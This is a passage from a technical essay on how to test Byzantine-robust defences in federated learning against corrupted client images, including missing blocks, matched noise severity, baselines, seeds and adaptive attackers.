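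Cost does not limit accidental damage in the same way, because no attacker has to pay for it. In a federation of 100 hospitals, one hospital with a bad scanner makes up 1% of the clients, ten times the limit for altered data. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that bad data did no harm in federations of this size, even under plain averaging. But in their scenario the bad data came from individual patients or customers, not from a scanner that damages every image a hospital holds.

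## How should a defence be tested before it is called robust?

A defence that withstands Gaussian noise or designed attacks may still fail on missing blocks, so researchers need to test missing blocks directly. Few have come close to doing so. Many papers rely on easy datasets and simple attacks, and the main testing tools do not provide correctly labelled images with missing blocks. A fair test would also compare different kinds of damage at equal strength and check whether the damage harms the model at all.

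### What reviews of past tests found

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences in *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025). About 40% relied on simple attacks such as random Gaussian updates, wrong labels or reversed updates. About 30% used only MNIST's handwritten digits, and half gave every client a similar mix of classes. Only two papers measured accuracy for individual clients.

Khan and colleagues then re-ran some of the defences on harder tasks. With 20% of clients malicious, an attack on the trimmed mean hardly changed accuracy on MNIST but lowered it by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update, detected every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without a false alarm, even after Khan and colleagues slightly altered the images or labels. It detected no malicious clients on FEMNIST, where each client holds a different person's handwriting.

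Even the method used to spread classes unevenly across clients affected the result. On Fashion-MNIST, two common methods at their most uneven settings gave similar accuracy without an attack (84% and 86%), but under attack the trimmed mean reached 75% with one and 59% with the other. The method that gave 75% sorts clients into groups whose members have almost the same mix of classes, so honest updates within a group stay close together. The other method draws each client's mix from a Dirichlet distribution, which also gives clients different amounts of data.

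Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two datasets, with two training methods and both even and uneven data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Averaged over the attacks on updates, four defences did worse than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and six on MNIST. Another, FoolsGold, failed to run on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not suit the data. With uneven data, FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80%, while the next best defences reached about 66%.

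Khan and colleagues call random Gaussian updates a naive attack, while Zhang and colleagues rank them among the most damaging. Both views can be right, because Krum and the median generally stop the noise while some outlier detectors do not. The weak detectors lower the average accuracy across all defences, which on CIFAR-10 was 50% under Gaussian updates, compared with 71% without an attack and 70% under the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues.

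Zhang and colleagues explain that the small-shift attack did little on CIFAR-10 because the formula for its strength gave too low a value. The ranking of attacks therefore depended partly on the strength used for each one. Unequal strengths can also distort a comparison between noise and missing blocks.

### What the testing tools include

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source Python library for testing robust aggregation. The user lists the clients, data, attacks and aggregation rules in one configuration file, and the library runs every combination. It includes most of the rules described earlier and nearest-neighbour mixing, and it can vary how evenly classes are spread across clients.

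For each number of bad clients and level of unevenness, the library records the best accuracy a rule reaches during training under each attack, then reports the lowest of these figures. If a rule reaches 75%, 70% and 40% under three attacks, its score is 40%. Averaging the three figures would obscure the failure under the third attack. But because the score uses the best accuracy during training, it can miss a later collapse. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* recommends averaging over the last tenth of the rounds and reporting how much the results vary between those rounds.

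None of the tools examined here offers a test with missing image blocks and correct labels. González and colleagues list wrong labels and several kinds of altered updates. According to ByzFL's documentation, its *Gaussian* attack replaces the update with a random vector. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues changes images only to add backdoor patterns, and fltest, a smaller tool, does the same according to its *Attacks* page.

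The *Attacks* page of the simulator InteFL describes the closest match. InteFL can add Gaussian noise to a client's images and leave the labels correct. It can also stamp a small square or cross on the images, even at a random position, but it then changes their labels to a class the attacker chose.

Testing a defence against missing blocks would not take much work. In ByzFL, for example, a researcher could remove blocks from some clients' images before training, then let those clients train as honest ones do, without using the library's code for malicious clients.

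### A grid of corruptions

The following grid would separate the shape of the damage from its strength and from the effect of the labels.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Corruption | Gaussian noise, scattered black pixels, a black block, a block copied from another image |
| Severity | Mild, medium, severe |
| Share of corrupted clients | 10%, 30% |
| Classes across clients | Even, uneven |
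| Labels on damaged images | Correct, wrong |

The listed corruptions can be compared directly. Scattered black pixels and a black block can remove the same number of pixels, so any difference in the results comes from the shape of the damage. A black block and a copied block can cover the same area, so any difference comes from what fills it. The pooled kidney-stone results of Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues do not allow these comparisons.

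The grid has 96 settings, so testing a defence five times on each takes 480 training runs, which is practical for small networks. Scott and colleagues did 450 runs for their study of corrupted images and labels. A few extra runs with wrong labels on intact images would show how much of the harm comes from the labels alone.

Severity should describe how badly each image is damaged. In the FedNS study, Li and colleagues define the share of a client's images that are damaged as a separate quantity. A camera with a dead patch damages every image, so the main test grid should also damage every image, and an additional test can cover smaller shares.

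The tester should also save the damaged images once and reuse them in every round, since a corrupted file does not change between rounds. Scott and colleagues drew new Gaussian noise each time, which gives the network more variety and makes the noise more like data augmentation.

If the server picks only some clients each round, the tester should draw them at random. Fixing the number of bad clients per round can imply many more bad clients overall than the tester intended. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* calculates that an attacker must control 71 of 100 clients to have at least four among the ten chosen in 99% of rounds.

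### Making the damage equally strong

Suppose a defence catches clients whose images have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, but misses clients with a small black block covering a sixteenth of each image. The noise changes the images more than 50 times as much as the block does, measured by total squared change. This difference in strength alone could explain the result.

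Gaussian noise matches a missing block in strength when both produce the same average squared change per pixel. Setting a pixel to zero produces a squared change equal to the square of its value. If those squares average 0.28, roughly the figure for CIFAR-10, zeroing a quarter of the pixels produces an average squared change of 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.07 over the whole image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ produces an average squared change of σ², so the matching σ is √0.07, or about 0.26. The matching σ is about 0.13 for a block covering a sixteenth of the image and 0.37 for one covering half.

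The tester should measure how much the noise changes the image after the software clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. For a black pixel, clipping removes every negative noise value and halves the average squared change.

InteFL sets noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. If the signal is the average squared pixel value, noise that changes the pixels as much as a missing quarter does has a ratio of 4, or 6 decibels, however bright the image. The simulator's documentation describes 15 decibels as moderate noise and 5 as enough to make images barely recognisable. A person could still recognise most pictures with a quarter missing, so an equal pixel change does not mean an equal loss of information.

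Copied blocks are harder to match to black blocks by the size of the pixel change. With an average pixel value of 0.47, the variance is about 0.06, and two unrelated pixels differ by 0.12 in average squared value. Copying in a quarter of another image changes the picture by only 0.03, so the tester would have to replace 58% of the image to match the black block's 0.07. Even replacing the whole image would not match a black block that covers half of it. The tester can keep the area equal in the main grid and repeat the medium setting with an equal pixel change.

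Severity can also be matched by its effect on training. The table compares three ways to do it.

| Match by | How to set the severity | What a difference in detection reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel change | Equalise the average squared change to the images | Whether the pattern of damage matters when its size is equal |
| Local accuracy loss | Train on one client's damaged images alone and equalise the drop in accuracy on clean test images | Whether the defence misses one of two equally harmful kinds of damage |
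| Update distance | Train from the same model on intact and damaged images and equalise the distance between the two updates | Whether the defence responds to the direction of the shift as well as its size |

Matching corruptions by how much each lowers the accuracy of a client's own model comes closest to what an operator cares about, but it needs many training runs, and a match may not exist. If noise helps training, no moderate amount of it will match a missing block that lowers accuracy by five points. The harm to the client's model may also differ from the harm to the shared model, which learns from intact images too.

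Matching corruptions by update distance helps to investigate why a defence fails. If Krum catches noise but misses a block at the same update distance, the size of the shift cannot explain the difference. However, this method hides the possibility that ordinary missing blocks barely shift the update. In the two-pixel example, a client that loses both pixels together sends the same average update as an honest one at every severity, so its update distance could never match the noisy client's.

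Pixel change is the best choice for the main grid because other researchers can reproduce it without training anything. The tester can also record update distances and local accuracy losses for the same settings to show where the three measures disagree.

### Three baselines

A detector that misses every client with missing blocks has failed only if those clients harm the model. To find out, the tester needs three runs without the defence:

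1. Plain averaging with the corrupted clients included.
2. Plain averaging with the corrupted clients removed.
3. Plain averaging with the same clients' images left intact.

The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the baselines work. They describe four defences tested with 30% of clients corrupted.

| Invented case | Plain averaging | Corrupted clients removed | All clients clean | With the defence | Corrupted clients excluded |
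|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed threat | 70% | 78% | 80% | 70% | None |
| Stopped threat | 70% | 78% | 80% | 77% | 90% |
| Harmless damage, kept | 79.5% | 78% | 80% | 79.5% | None |
| Harmless damage, excluded | 79.5% | 78% | 80% | 78% | All |

The defences in the first and third cases both had a detection rate of zero. In the first case, this hurt the model, because removing the corrupted clients would have raised accuracy by eight points. In the third, removing them would have lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, so keeping them was better, whether or not the defence detected the damage. The defence in the last case detected every corrupted client but made the model worse.

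The two-point gap between the second and third baselines is the performance lost by discarding the excluded clients' data. Even a detector that excludes clients perfectly cannot recover this loss, but a method that repairs those clients' images or gives the clients a smaller weight might recover some of it.

Readers could not see any of this from a single accuracy figure for the defence. If a paper reported only the 78% accuracy from the last case, next to 80% for a clean federation, the defence would look nearly perfect.

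The two extra baselines require few runs. The baseline that removes the corrupted clients doesn't need to be repeated for each type of corruption, because the remaining data are the same. For the grid above, it takes 20 runs (two shares, two ways of spreading the classes and five repetitions), and the clean baseline takes ten. The server should average the same number of clients per round in each baseline wherever possible, because averaging fewer clients can itself lower accuracy.

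Scott and colleagues ran the first and third baselines. Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points in every setting. When 60% of the images on eight of ten clients were noisy, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 70.8%, against 69.7% with clean data. Wrong labels on the same share of images lowered it to 31.1%. Yet the noisy clients were often easy to find. On CIFAR-10, a measure of the model's uncertainty ranked a noisy client above a clean one 85% of the time, averaged over all settings. Excluding the noisy clients would probably have lowered accuracy, but Scott and colleagues did not run the baseline that would confirm this.

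Khan and colleagues used the second baseline to test FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack by estimating what honest clients would have sent, with occasional real updates to correct the estimates. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while training a new model without the malicious clients reached about 80% with the same amount of communication.

The defence also needs a run in which every client is clean, to measure any accuracy the operator would lose by using it even if no camera ever failed.

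### Detection rates, rare classes and repeated runs

For every setting, testers should report the share of corrupted clients and the share of honest clients that the defence excludes. For rules such as the median, which exclude no clients, they can report only accuracy and how far the combined update is from the average of the honest clients' updates.

Some clients look suspicious even when their images are intact. Scott and colleagues scored clients in runs without corruption, then compared the clients that were corrupted in other runs with the rest. On CIFAR-10, a client from the first group ranked above one from the second between 36% and 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A detection rate is therefore convincing only if it is much higher than the rate for the same clients with intact images.

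A test should also report accuracy for each class. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because the tenth class, now the most common, kept it high, but the average of the ten class accuracies was 52%. Under an attack on the trimmed mean, overall accuracy was 48% and the class average was 27%.

On FEMNIST, the shared model's accuracy under attack was 66% overall but lower for most clients. A hospital that joins a federation needs to know how accurate the model is on its own data, particularly if its scanner differs from those of the other members.

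The tester should run each setting several times, with a new random seed each time to change how the data are divided, which clients are corrupted, where the blocks fall and what weights the network starts with. All defences should share the same seeds, so the tester can compare them run by run.

Three repetitions are often too few. For example, Scott and colleagues detected noisy CIFAR-10 images slightly better with uncertainty than with loss, by an average of 2.9 percentage points over three seeds. A 95% confidence interval calculated from their three results runs from just below zero to about six points, so the advantage could be due to chance. Five seeds with the same spread would halve the width of the interval.

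### Keeping some corruptions out of the tuning

A researcher who sees that a detector misses missing blocks can lower its threshold and test again. The second result will look better, but it no longer shows how the detector treats damage it has not met before. To preserve that information, the researcher can divide the corruptions in advance:

1. Choose all thresholds and settings using clean clients, Gaussian noise and scattered black pixels.
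2. Record these choices and stop changing them.
3. Test the black and copied blocks once.
4. Report the results for the two groups separately.

A defence should be tested on a type of corruption that was not used to tune it. Tuning a detector on strong noise and testing it on weak noise does not meet this requirement, because both are the same type. Repeating the test with a different type held out each time would show whether the result depends on which type was held out, but the detector must be retuned from scratch each time.

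A researcher can also set the detector's threshold using honest clients alone, for example so that it excludes 5% of them, and then measure how many corrupted clients it catches under each type of corruption. The threshold then doesn't depend on Gaussian noise, and different detectors are easier to compare because they all have the same false-alarm rate. This method still relies on the honest clients in the tuning data being as varied as the real ones.

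A defence's settings should also stay the same across datasets or follow a rule stated in advance. FoolsGold's failure on CIFAR-10 shows how much a defence can depend on settings chosen for other data.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Random corruption tests how a defence handles faults. A defence that is claimed to be secure must also be tested against an attacker who knows its rule and thresholds. Khan and colleagues designed such an attack on FLDetector. Their attacker calculates the update that FLDetector will predict for the attacker's own client, then adds a harmful change about as large as an ordinary prediction error.

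FLDetector found every attacker on MNIST in the earlier test. With 20% of clients malicious and several local training passes, it missed all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of honest clients. On CIFAR-10, it missed 67% of attackers and wrongly flagged 17% of honest clients.

ByzFL automates part of this work. For two of its attacks, the library tries a range of strengths and picks the one that moves the combined update farthest from the honest average. This search would have avoided the weak setting that Zhang and colleagues noticed in their small-shift attack.

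An attacker limited to images can search as well, though it has to work through training:

1. Create many versions of the client's images, with blocks in different places, colours and sizes.
2. Train on each version and estimate the score that the defence would give the resulting update.
3. Discard the versions that the defence would exclude.
4. Use the version that raises the error on clean test images the most.

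The search estimates the harm a hostile client could do with blocks alone. It does not estimate how often a broken camera would get past the defence, so the two results belong in separate tables.

Attackers can also combine methods. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, consider groups of attackers that use different attacks in the same round or send decoys to distract the server. None of the defences they examined withstood every attack. They point out that a defence can depend on assumptions about attackers even if it needs no information about them. For example, limiting the length of updates relies on the assumption that bad updates are unusually long.

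Mixed faults can cause similar trouble by accident, as in the earlier example where noisy clients raised a detector's cut-off. So the grid should include a few runs with both noise and missing blocks.

### What a finite test can establish

No list of corruptions proves a defence robust, because the next camera fault may not be on it. This applies to the grid above as much as to Gaussian noise. ByzFL's worst-case score has the same limit because it covers only the attacks on the user's list. Adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it, so scores based on different lists are not comparable.

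Tests can still support a narrower claim about damage that occurs at random. Suppose a tester makes 60 independent runs, each with a new corrupted client and randomly placed blocks, and the defence catches the client every time. If the true miss rate were 5% or more, the defence would catch all 60 less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The tester can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 5% for blocks of that size, on similar clients and data. This result does not apply to other faults, or to an attacker who chooses where to place the blocks.

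Worst-case guarantees, such as those based on the robustness coefficient κ, cover damage that nobody thought to test, but they can be too loose to be useful. In the earlier example with a million parameters, Krum's guarantee allowed an error 260 times as large as the drift that two shifted clients caused under plain averaging.

The guarantee also limits a distance, which does not directly measure accuracy. Two errors of the same length can have quite different effects, and one might ruin recognition of a single rare disease. Uneven data makes the limit looser still. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that nearest-neighbour mixing and bucketing, two common remedies for uneven data, perform much worse when the share of bad clients is high.

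A tester can connect the guarantee to accuracy by measuring the honest spread V in a clean run and calculating the error the guarantee allows, √(κV). The tester then moves the combined update by that distance, first in random directions and then in the direction that raises the error on test images fastest, and measures accuracy after each move. If accuracy collapses, the guarantee alone is too weak to protect the model, and the evidence for the defence has to come from the tests.
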